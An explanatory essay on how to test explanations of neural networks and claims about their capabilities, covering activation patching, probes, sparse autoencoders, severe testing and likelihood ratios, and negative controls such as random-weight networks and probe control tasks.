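# Choosing hard test cases for explanations of AI models and claims about their capabilities

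## What does an explanation of a neural network claim?

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the form of the function and the data, and a training procedure sets the weights. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to answer a question, and in most cases nobody knows them. Interpretability researchers try to recover those steps. Their explanations are claims about which internal parts or computations of a model produce a behaviour, or about what in the input causes it. A separate line of research makes capability claims, which are claims that a model has a general ability, such as planning or tracking what other people believe.

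Explanations of AI models and claims about their capabilities both start from a limited set of examples, and many that fit those examples have failed on others. To find cases that would expose such a failure, researchers must first know what the claim asserts. This can be unclear because the same kind of accuracy figure or diagram is used to support quite different assertions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe interpretability work as a cycle in which researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and check the proposal. They add that the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

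### The parts of a language model

Most of the explanations discussed here are of transformer language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. If $x$ is the input and $f^{(l)}$ is the function that layer $l$ computes, then the activations of layer $l$ are $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, with $a^{(0)} = x$. The activations depend on the input, but the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

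A typical layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a block of neurons, which processes each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total at that position, called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can estimate how much a single head added directly to an answer's score. But later components also use the head's output, so its total effect may be larger or smaller than its direct contribution.

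### Four things that researchers put to the test

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each part of an input by its importance for the output. Many methods compute these scores from the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if each part of the input, such as a pixel, changed slightly. For a photograph that a network labels "cat", the map might highlight the ears. The proposed explanation is that the ears made the network answer "cat".

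A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To look for a representation of truth, they might run a model on many true and false statements, save the activations at one layer, and train a probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. They then measure the probe's accuracy on statements not used in training.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find better ones. It is a second network that rewrites the activations $a$ as a few active features from a large dictionary, and its training minimises

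$$\lVert a - \psi(\phi(a)) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \phi(a) \rVert_1 .$$

Here $\phi$ turns activations into feature values and $\psi$ turns those values back into activations. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, pushes most feature values to zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "requests for medical advice". The label is a further hypothesis, because the training objective doesn't involve labels.

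A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. Researchers often score a circuit's faithfulness by comparing its outputs with those of the full model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness. It also describes a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's intermediate activations at each layer. The stricter standard is needed to distinguish procedures that produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

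### Ablation, patching and the size of an effect

In ablation, researchers replace a component's output and look at what changes to find out whether the component matters. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on another input. The last option, resample ablation, is one type of activation patching.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations of, say, one layer, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with the saved activations in place of that layer's own. If the model now favours "Paris", the patched layer carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. The experiment doesn't test what the two runs share, such as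 the computation that makes the answer a city. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model handles the language of the prompt.

The direction of the patch matters too. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run ("noising") shows which activations are necessary for the answer "Rome". Putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. When the other prompt is random words, noising picks out the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because restoring the head's output does not restore the word "Peace". If the circuit instead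 had two parts that could each produce the answer alone, noising either one would change nothing, and denoising either one would restore the answer.

How large a change counts depends on the measure. Suppose that the full model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and that a proposed circuit, with everything else ablated, gives 0.6 and 0.4. By accuracy the two are identical, as both rank "Rome" first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. With $P$ for the full model and $Q$ for the circuit,

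$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226 .$$

A value of zero would mean identical distributions. The order matters, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.311.

KL divergence also detects when a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out attention heads that consistently lower the score of the right answer. If the circuit gave "Rome" 0.99, the gap between the two logits would rise from about 2.2 to 4.6, which looks like more than complete success, but the KL divergence would be about 0.144, where a perfect match would give zero. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence also picks up variation unrelated to the task, and for exploratory work they trust the difference between logits most.

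### From "the information is there" to "this is how it works"

Suppose researchers say that a layer "represents the city" in the Colosseum example. This could mean any of five claims, each of which needs a different test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Present: the activations contain information about the city | Train a probe and measure its accuracy on new prompts |
| Used: the model's answer depends on that information | Alter the information inside the model and see whether the answer follows |
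| Sufficient: this part is enough to bring about the answer | Patch its Colosseum activations into the Louvre run |
| Necessary: the answer fails without this part | Patch Louvre activations into the Colosseum run, and check whether other parts compensate |
| General: the account holds across its stated scope | Repeat the tests on landmarks and phrasings from across that scope, including ones unlike the original examples |

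The step from showing that information is present in a model to claiming that the model uses it has drawn the most attention. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example from Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe on the full activations was right every time at all 32 layers, so it could not have singled out layer 5, where interventions had their largest effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. A probe could read the count from final-layer activations even though patching them no longer affected the answer. Patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them, so a probe's poor performance on part of a model is weak evidence that the model doesn't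 use that part.

Inspecting the probe more closely does not solve the problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a true/false probe into sparse-autoencoder features and ablated different groups of them. The features that lined up best with the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for saying that a model's activations "represent" a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. To meet the last condition, an experimenter who patches in the activations for "Louvre" should be able to predict that the model will treat the Colosseum as a building in Paris, not merely that it will perform worse.

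Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, arrange such claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Their running example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer. A successful intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may also produce refusal, or that the effect will persist when someone tries a new way of tricking the model.

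Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often the wording went beyond the evidence. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This figure is uncertain because the classification relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use by convention with no strong causal meaning. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Even so, readers cannot tell from the verb how a claim was tested.

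The sources differ on what it takes to show necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of it. Joshi and colleagues place it on the counterfactual rung, above anything that an average over many prompts can show. Counterfactuals are unusually easy to approximate in a neural network, since an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one part altered. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. When researchers ablate certain attention heads, "backup" heads that normally contribute little take over some of the work. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. Whether the original heads were necessary then depends on whether the experimenter lets the backups respond. A claim of necessity is incomplete unless it states this choice and the replacement value.

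An explanation should also state which inputs it covers. Every patching result comes from a particular set of prompts and doesn't support conclusions about behaviour on others. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers state each claim in a common form, as a set of components, connections, interventions and measured outcomes. They would then repeat the tests on out-of-distribution cases, which come from a different source or follow a different pattern than the data behind the claim.

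### Claims about abilities

A capability claim is about what a model can do, regardless of how the model does it, and its scope extends beyond the particular items tested. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items that share structured conditions. Under this definition, a benchmark's name does not identify a capability. Nor does one wrong answer show that the model lacks the capability, since ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the model's answer may have caused the error.

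Capability claims and mechanistic explanations also often describe different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that capability evaluations typically measure a whole system, including the prompt, the tools and the method for choosing among possible outputs. Mechanistic explanations concern only the network. Changing the prompt can therefore raise a capability score without changing the network's weights.

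Success or failure on a task is therefore weaker evidence about a model's internals than it may seem. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that must choose between class zero and class one and always answers zero, even though its score for one determines the right answer exactly. For example, the score for zero might always be 1, while the score for one is 0.2 when zero is correct and 0.8 when one is correct. If both classes are equally common, the model gets half the items right, the same as guessing, but someone who read its score for one could get them all right.

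Correct answers can also make a model seem more capable than it is. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes popular datasets that asked whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often predict the right label after seeing only one of the two sentences, so a high score did not show that a model could compare them.

### From intuition to claims that can fail

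The complaint that explanations are too hard to refute is older than most of the methods above. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied on intuition, and especially on striking pictures. They examined two popular approaches at the time, saliency maps and studies of single neurons. In both, researchers had tended to show individual examples that looked right, often without a baseline or a statement of what result would have counted against the explanation. A picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding even if it doesn't reflect the network. Adebayo and colleagues had already found in 2018 that many saliency methods gave nearly the same picture after the network's weights were replaced with random ones.

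Leavitt and Morcos illustrated the remedy by improving one hypothesis in stages. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), cannot be tested because it is unclear what result would show it to be false. The second predicts that such neurons exist. This can be tested, but finding some proves little, because they might exist by chance or play no part in how the network works. The third predicts that ablating these neurons will lower accuracy on test data. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, which would be supported if removing such a pattern did more damage than removing single neurons.

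The improvement comes mostly from including a rival hypothesis. A drop in accuracy alone would be consistent with both hypotheses, but comparing the two drops can provide evidence against one of them. Leavitt and Morcos also credit the final version with separating necessity from sufficiency. That seems generous, because both of its experiments remove something, and they write that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient.

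The habits they criticised persist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists carefully selected examples, incompatible metrics and under-reported reproducibility among the field's problems. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism from run to run and the interpretation holds under small perturbations and on new kinds of input. This is broader than the usual requirement that another laboratory obtain the same numbers. A claim is predictive if it specifies what the model will do under conditions that nobody has yet tried.

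Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against these three standards, and none meets them all. Probing does best on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two, sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and explanations from attention patterns fail on all three. These grades are judgements in a position paper, not measurements, and a grade for a whole family is weak evidence about any single claim made with its methods.

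Their main example shows what the standards are for. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it writes "El doctor". One neuron controls the masculine "el". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession and is biased, or it might respond to men, in which case its role in choosing "el" implies no bias. Every sentence that resembles the training data is consistent with both explanations, so collecting more of them can't show which is right. A researcher could find out by testing the model on a sentence about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not.

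## What makes a test case hard?

The sentence about a woman who is a doctor is useful because the two readings of the neuron predict different activations. The neuron's activation should be high if it responds to doctors and low if it responds to men. A case tests any claim to the extent that rival claims predict a different result. A hard case is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false, because a rival predicts something else. If the claim and its main rivals all predict the same result, the case is easy. Hardness is a matter of degree and depends on which rivals the researcher has in mind.

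### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), traces his version of this idea to Vienna in 1919, when he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper described a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold, because he worried that the earlier cases might have been no sounder than this one. A theory gains no support from either of two opposite behaviors if it fits both. Adler's theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it (he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime) and also a man who dies trying to save the child (he needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue).

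Einstein's theory of gravitation made the risky prediction that stars close to the sun would appear slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers could check this by photographing the same stars during an eclipse and at night. Popper calls a prediction risky if, without the theory, we would have expected a result that refutes the theory. He adds in a footnote that classical physics also predicts about half of the shift, if light behaves like a projectile. Astronomers therefore had to measure the size of the shift to test Einstein's theory against classical physics.

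The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that Popper never adequately defined a severe test. Her minimal requirement is that data do not support a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little chance of finding flaws. Her fuller version, which she restates in *Severe Testing* (2025), requires that the data agree with the hypothesis and that the hypothesis would very probably not have passed so well if it were false.

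In one of her examples, researchers at Duke University built a model to predict which chemotherapy would help a patient, and more than 100 people signed up for trials that relied on it. A student revealed that the researchers had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When a team at another cancer centre kept the training and test samples separate, the predictions were no better than chance. Because of how the samples were chosen, the model would have passed its original test whether or not it worked.

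### How much one case can tell

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the disagreement between two claims. Let $D$ be the claim that the neuron responds to doctors, $M$ the claim that it responds to men, and $x$ the result of a test. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid x)}{P(M \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid D)}{P(x \mid M)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(M)} .$$

The last fraction is the odds before the test. The middle one is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each claim. Lee and colleagues give no probabilities for their example, so we will assume the neuron fires 95 per cent of the time on whatever it responds to and 5 per cent of the time on everything else.

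| Sentence about | Chance of firing if "doctor" is right | Chance of firing if "male" is right | Ratio, doctor to male, if it fires | Ratio if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who is a doctor | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| A woman who is a doctor | 95% | 5% | 19 | 1/19 |
| A man who is not a doctor | 5% | 95% | 1/19 | 19 |
| A woman who is not a doctor | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who starts at even odds and tests a hundred male doctors still has even odds, because each test multiplies them by 1. Testing a single female doctor then moves the odds to 19 to 1, in favour of "doctor" if the neuron fires and in favour of "male" if it stays silent. Women who are not doctors don't help to decide between these two readings, but they would help to test a third, that the neuron fires on any mention of a person.

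Most real cases fall between these two. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, measure the value of a planned test by the average size of the logarithm of this ratio across the possible results. This value is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ for the female doctor and zero for the male doctor. A sentence about a doctor called Robin might make the neuron fire 95 per cent of the time if "doctor" is right and 80 per cent if "male" is right, because most Robins in the data are men. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the value of this test is about 0.32, roughly a ninth of the value for the female doctor.

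Several hard cases provide more evidence than one only if they are independent. Two firings on unrelated sentences about female doctors would give odds of 361 to 1. But ten sentences that differ only in the woman's name could all produce the same misleading result for the same reason, so they may provide little more evidence than one.

### When beating one rival is not enough

A claim can beat its rival decisively even when both are wrong. Suppose the neuron fires on 12 of 20 independent sentences about female doctors. The likelihood ratio is $19^{12-8} = 130{,}321$ in favour of "doctor". But if that reading were right, the neuron should have fired about 19 times, and the chance of it firing 12 times or fewer would be about three in a million. Neither reading is right as it stands. Perhaps the neuron responds to surgeons, and 12 of the sentences mentioned surgery.

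Mayo calls it a fallacy to treat a claim's win over one rival as good evidence for that claim when other possibilities remain. In an example she takes from van Dongen and colleagues, a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio favouring "90 per cent of swans are white" over that claim is infinite. But one white swan does almost nothing to rule out 30 per cent or 60 per cent.

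Van Dongen and colleagues had used swans to make a different point, that a test's severity depends on which alternative the claim is compared with. The same white swan is decisive if the alternative is that all swans are black, but nearly uninformative if the alternative is that fewer than 80 per cent are white. They conclude that researchers should compare a claim with its most plausible and best-tested competitors. The two positions are compatible, because someone choosing cases can start with the strongest competitor and keep looking for others after the claim has beaten it.

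The two views disagree about whether it matters when a hypothesis was stated. Van Dongen and colleagues defend a view on which the likelihood ratio is the same whether a researcher stated the hypothesis in advance or made it up to fit the data. Mayo thinks this is a serious flaw, because a researcher who is free to invent hypotheses can nearly always find one that fits. Her worry applies to feature labels. Someone who reads the 20 texts on which a feature is most active, and then words a label to cover all 20, was bound to succeed. A defender of likelihood ratios can reply that such a label deserves low odds at the start, but then the conclusion depends on how low those odds are. Testing the label on new texts avoids the problem on either view. Mayo doesn't think that stating a hypothesis first guarantees a good test, since researchers who do so can still be biased. She also accepts that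 the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently.

### Where hard cases come from

Five kinds of case come up repeatedly in tests of explanations. The claim that the neuron responds to doctors can illustrate each of them.

A typical case, such as "The doctor lost a stethoscope", comes from the middle of the claim's scope. It can reveal that the original effect was a fluke or came from a bug in the code. Failing a typical case is strong evidence against the claim, but passing one shows only that there is an effect to explain.

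Boundary cases lie at the edge of the claim's scope, for example text that mentions a dentist, a vet, a medical student or a doctor of philosophy. They show where the neuron stops responding, and they often show that nobody had decided what the claim covers. A neuron that doesn't respond to vets counts against the claim only if "doctor" was meant to include them.

A near miss resembles the inputs that an explanation covers but lacks the property named in the explanation. "The nurse lost a stethoscope" suggests a hospital but doesn't mention a doctor, and "She doctored the accounts" contains the letters of "doctor" but doesn't refer to the profession. If the neuron fires on these, it probably responds to something that usually accompanies doctors. The sentence about a female doctor is a near miss for the "male" reading because it resembles the sentences that support that reading but has no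 man in it.

Adversarial cases are found by searching for the inputs where the claim fits worst. A program might scan a million sentences for the largest gaps between the predicted and the actual activation. The search can expose rival explanations that nobody had thought of, but it doesn't show how often the claim fails. If the "doctor" reading were true and the neuron missed 5 per cent of doctors at random, a thousand sentences about doctors would still contain about 50 exceptions. The researcher therefore has to work out what the exceptions have in common and then test new sentences of that kind.

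Out-of-distribution cases can show that a claim depended on a coincidence in the data behind it, such as every doctor being a man. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Kissane and others trained sparse autoencoders on the same model with different data. A "refusal" feature they had identified in chat-formatted text did not carry over to web text. This counts against the claim that the feature represents refusal in general, though a claim limited to chats could still be true.

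An unusual case can still be easy. A sentence about a male doctor in a seventeenth-century letter may be unlike anything in the training data, but both explanations predict that the neuron will fire on it.

### Hard for the model or hard for the explanation

People also call a case hard when the model gets it wrong, but this is a separate property. A modern model can easily translate "Maria is a doctor", yet the two readings of the neuron predict different things for that sentence. A long algebra problem that the model may get wrong doesn't help us choose between explanations if they all predict that it will fail.

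A test is often worse when the model finds it difficult. For example, if the model doesn't recognise the name of the woman in the sentence as female, the neuron might fire under either reading, and the researcher would wrongly count the result in favour of "doctor". The exception is when an explanation predicts particular mistakes. If someone claims that a model checks a sum by looking only at the last digit, then a wrong total with the right last digit should fool it, and that mistake would be evidence for the claim.

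### Choosing a case

The following steps apply to most explanations, and to capability claims with small changes.

1. Write down the claim and its scope. For the neuron, this means stating the model, the position in the sentence where the researcher will record the activation, the level that counts as firing, and whether vets are doctors.
2. Name the strongest rival. This is one that accounts for the existing results as well as the claim does. "The neuron responds to men" is a strong rival. "The neuron fires at random" is a weak one, and beating it proves little.
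3. Find an input or an intervention on which the two part. If the rival names a different property, look for cases that have one property without the other.
4. Check that the case is valid. In a model that reads from left to right, "The doctor lost her stethoscope" and "The doctor lost a stethoscope" are identical up to "lost". The activations at "doctor" cannot reflect the later "her", so a researcher who recorded the neuron there would have tested nothing. "Maria is a doctor" avoids this, provided that the model treats Maria as a woman elsewhere.
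5. Fix the expected result beforehand. With 20 independent sentences about female doctors, a researcher might decide that 17 or more firings support "doctor", that three or fewer support "male", and that anything in between counts against both. At the rates assumed above, a true "doctor" reading would miss its mark less than 2 per cent of the time.

Popper insisted on the last step. He asked which clinical observations would refute psychoanalysis itself, not merely one diagnosis, and whether analysts had ever agreed on any. Without such an agreement, a researcher can rescue a claim from almost any result by adding an assumption afterwards. (What to conclude when a claim does fail is a separate problem.)

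Naming the rival explanation is the hardest step, because researchers can only name those they have thought of. An adversarial search or a colleague who doubts the claim can help.

### Good pictures and missed binding sites

Research on DNA models shows that it matters who chooses the test cases and when. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, used a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. A manual check of 100 papers agreed with the model 98 per cent of the time. In 86 per cent of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on looking at the results and judging whether they made sense. Most showed one to three successes, and the researchers typically didn't disclose whether they had examined other examples.

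Zhou and colleagues then ran an experiment on transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help to control genes. Each factor favours a short pattern of DNA letters called a motif. Zhou and colleagues trained three existing DNA models to predict whether a given factor binds to a sequence, and used five attribution methods to score each letter's importance. For over 88,000 sequences, a database of experimental results gave the position of the motif. In each of these sequences, they took the motif-length stretch of letters with the highest total score and measured its overlap with the motif, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

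Each of the five transcription factors was chosen for what it would test. CTCF and MAX have long, clear motifs, so any valid method should succeed on them. GATA1 has a motif of about six letters, which tests precision. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model could predict their binding from the general mix of letters without locating the site. SP1 and TBP are therefore the hard cases for the claim that the scores mark the binding site, because scores that instead follow the mix of letters would often miss it. The results below are for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models.

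| Factor | Reason for choosing it | Model's accuracy | Overlap with the true site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Easy: long, clear motif | 95.0% | Medians above 0.5 |
| MAX | Easy: long, clear motif | 88.5% | Medians of about 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Very short motif | 94.1% | Medians of about 0.2 to 0.4, one method near 0 |
| SP1 | Surroundings rich in G and C | 87.2% | Close to 0 for the vast majority of sequences |
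| TBP | Surroundings rich in A and T | 85.3% | Close to 0 for the vast majority of sequences |

The model was right about SP1 and TBP more than 85 per cent of the time, so these cases were hard mainly for the explanations. Good pictures were still easy to find. Zhou and colleagues show one sequence in which the scores line up precisely with the motif, and another in which they peak well outside it. The database had positions for 1,808 SP1 sequences. If the scores had lined up well in only one in a hundred of these, an author who needed three pictures for a paper could have chosen from 18.

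Zhou and colleagues chose MAX as an easy case, but the methods did about as badly on it as on GATA1. A researcher's judgement that a case is easy is also a prediction, and researchers can check it only by running the case.

The overlaps may be low because the attribution methods missed binding sites that the model had found, or because the model relied on the mix of letters instead. In the second case, scores that follow the mix would describe the model correctly without showing where the binding sites are. Zhou and colleagues tested what the model used by masking letters in order of their scores and watching its prediction. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction stayed high through most of the masking, whichever method supplied the order. They take this to mean that no method reliably found what drove the model. However, a model that relied on the overall mix might behave the same way, because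 no small set of letters would carry the prediction. The experiment is strong evidence against reading these scores as maps of binding sites. It is weaker evidence about how well they describe the model, although the methods did disagree with one another. Even the best-matched pair had an average rank correlation of only 0.373, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

### Do unusual cases teach anything general?

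Searching for strange cases can take a lot of effort. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make this complaint in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* about research on oddities in how networks learn. One oddity is grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but only much later does well on new data. Another is double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. The papers that introduced these two oddities and a third had 7,272 citations in total by June 2025. Yet researchers have seen grokking mostly on small artificial datasets, and standard training practices tend to remove double descent.

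Jeffares and van der Schaar object most to explanations that fit one oddity and have no implications beyond it. To parody such explanations, they rounded the parameters of some networks, counted the prime numbers among them, and showed that the count tracked performance on new data in examples of both grokking and double descent. The pattern was real, but they don't expect it to be useful.

Their complaint applies to some searches for adversarial cases. A search can produce strange inputs indefinitely, and if a researcher adds an exception to the explanation for each one, the explanation will fit every known case but predict nothing new. Popper similarly argued that supporters can always rescue a theory by adding assumptions, but that doing so makes the theory less testable.

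But the prime number example also shows why hard cases are necessary. The networks that Jeffares and van der Schaar used to build their joke theory cannot show that it is false, but a new network might. They also accept that oddities are valuable as stress tests or counterexamples for broad theories. Double descent attracted interest because it seemed to contradict an existing broad claim, the basic statistical principle that a model large enough to overfit should only get worse as it grows further.

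Whether a case is unusual also depends on whether we compare it with the training data or with what people use the model for. Female doctors never appear in the toy training data, so by that measure they are as unusual as grokking, but people who use a translation model will write about them every day. Hardly anyone will ask for a translation of a string of random characters that makes the neuron fire. Such a string deserves attention if people have a reason to look for one, or if the failure suggests a rival explanation that also predicts failures on ordinary sentences.

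## Does the method find an explanation where none exists?

A sentence about a female doctor tests one claim about one neuron. Researchers can also test the method that produced the claim by running it on a negative control, a case where a sound method should find nothing. If the method returns a convincing explanation there too, its convincing explanations of real models are weaker evidence. If it is equally likely to return one whether or not there is anything to find, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the explanation is no evidence that there is something to find.

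### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. When they analyzed the scans with a standard method of the time, activity at some points in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations.

This happened because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. A brain scan covers many small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. Suppose there are 1,000 independent voxels with no signal, and a researcher accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. About 50 voxels will pass. Even with 20 voxels, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 voxels,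 the threshold for each would fall to 0.005 per cent, and the chance of any false positive would be at most 5 per cent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a neural network. The researchers gave BERT, an early transformer language model, random weights, so it could not have learned anything about opinions. They ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each one correlated with the sentence being positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing.

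The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect the individual correlations to remain significant after it. They consider this the easy kind of dead salmon. In the harder kind, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than what the same method finds in a random network.

### Random weights under a saliency map

Adebayo and colleagues applied this kind of control to saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They start with a network simple enough to explain completely, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a gradient-based explanation changes whenever the weights do. If a method produces the same map after the weights change, the map cannot show what the network learned.

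One study randomised the weights of trained image networks all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or one layer at a time with the others left alone, and compared the attribution maps from before and after. In a second test, it trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. It measured similarity with rank correlation and two measures of visual structure. According to a later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods found not to depend on the weights or the training data included guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, which tends to produce sharp, attractive maps.

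Results were more reassuring for methods that do not modify the gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all such methods it compared were sensitive to the weights. For one of them, integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized. But random weights can also make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map may change partly because of this noise.

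The choice of images matters too. If an image contains only one object, a map that traces edges may look much like one that marks what the network used. With two objects, the maps should differ. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contain more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape, another learned to name the digit, and a third had random weights. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of the random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from using images with only one object.

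### Random labels for a probe

A probe can score well because the activations contain the property or because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task from almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these cases apart. Their main example is a probe that reads a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

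To build the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 parts of speech at random, and it kept that label wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for example. They drew the labels in roughly the same proportions as in real text. No grammatical knowledge helps with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They then trained the same type of probe on both tasks and computed

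$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Part of speech, small network with 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, small network with 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
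| Which word each word depends on, small network with 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The first and third probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the third can also memorise most of a set of arbitrary word labels. Its 97.3 per cent is therefore weaker evidence that layer 1 represents grammar. The probe in the last row did slightly better on nonsense than on real sentence structure. Accuracy can also be a poor guide to where a model represents something. The linear probe on layer 1 is more accurate than the one on layer 2 but less selective, perhaps because words are easier to identify from layer 1.

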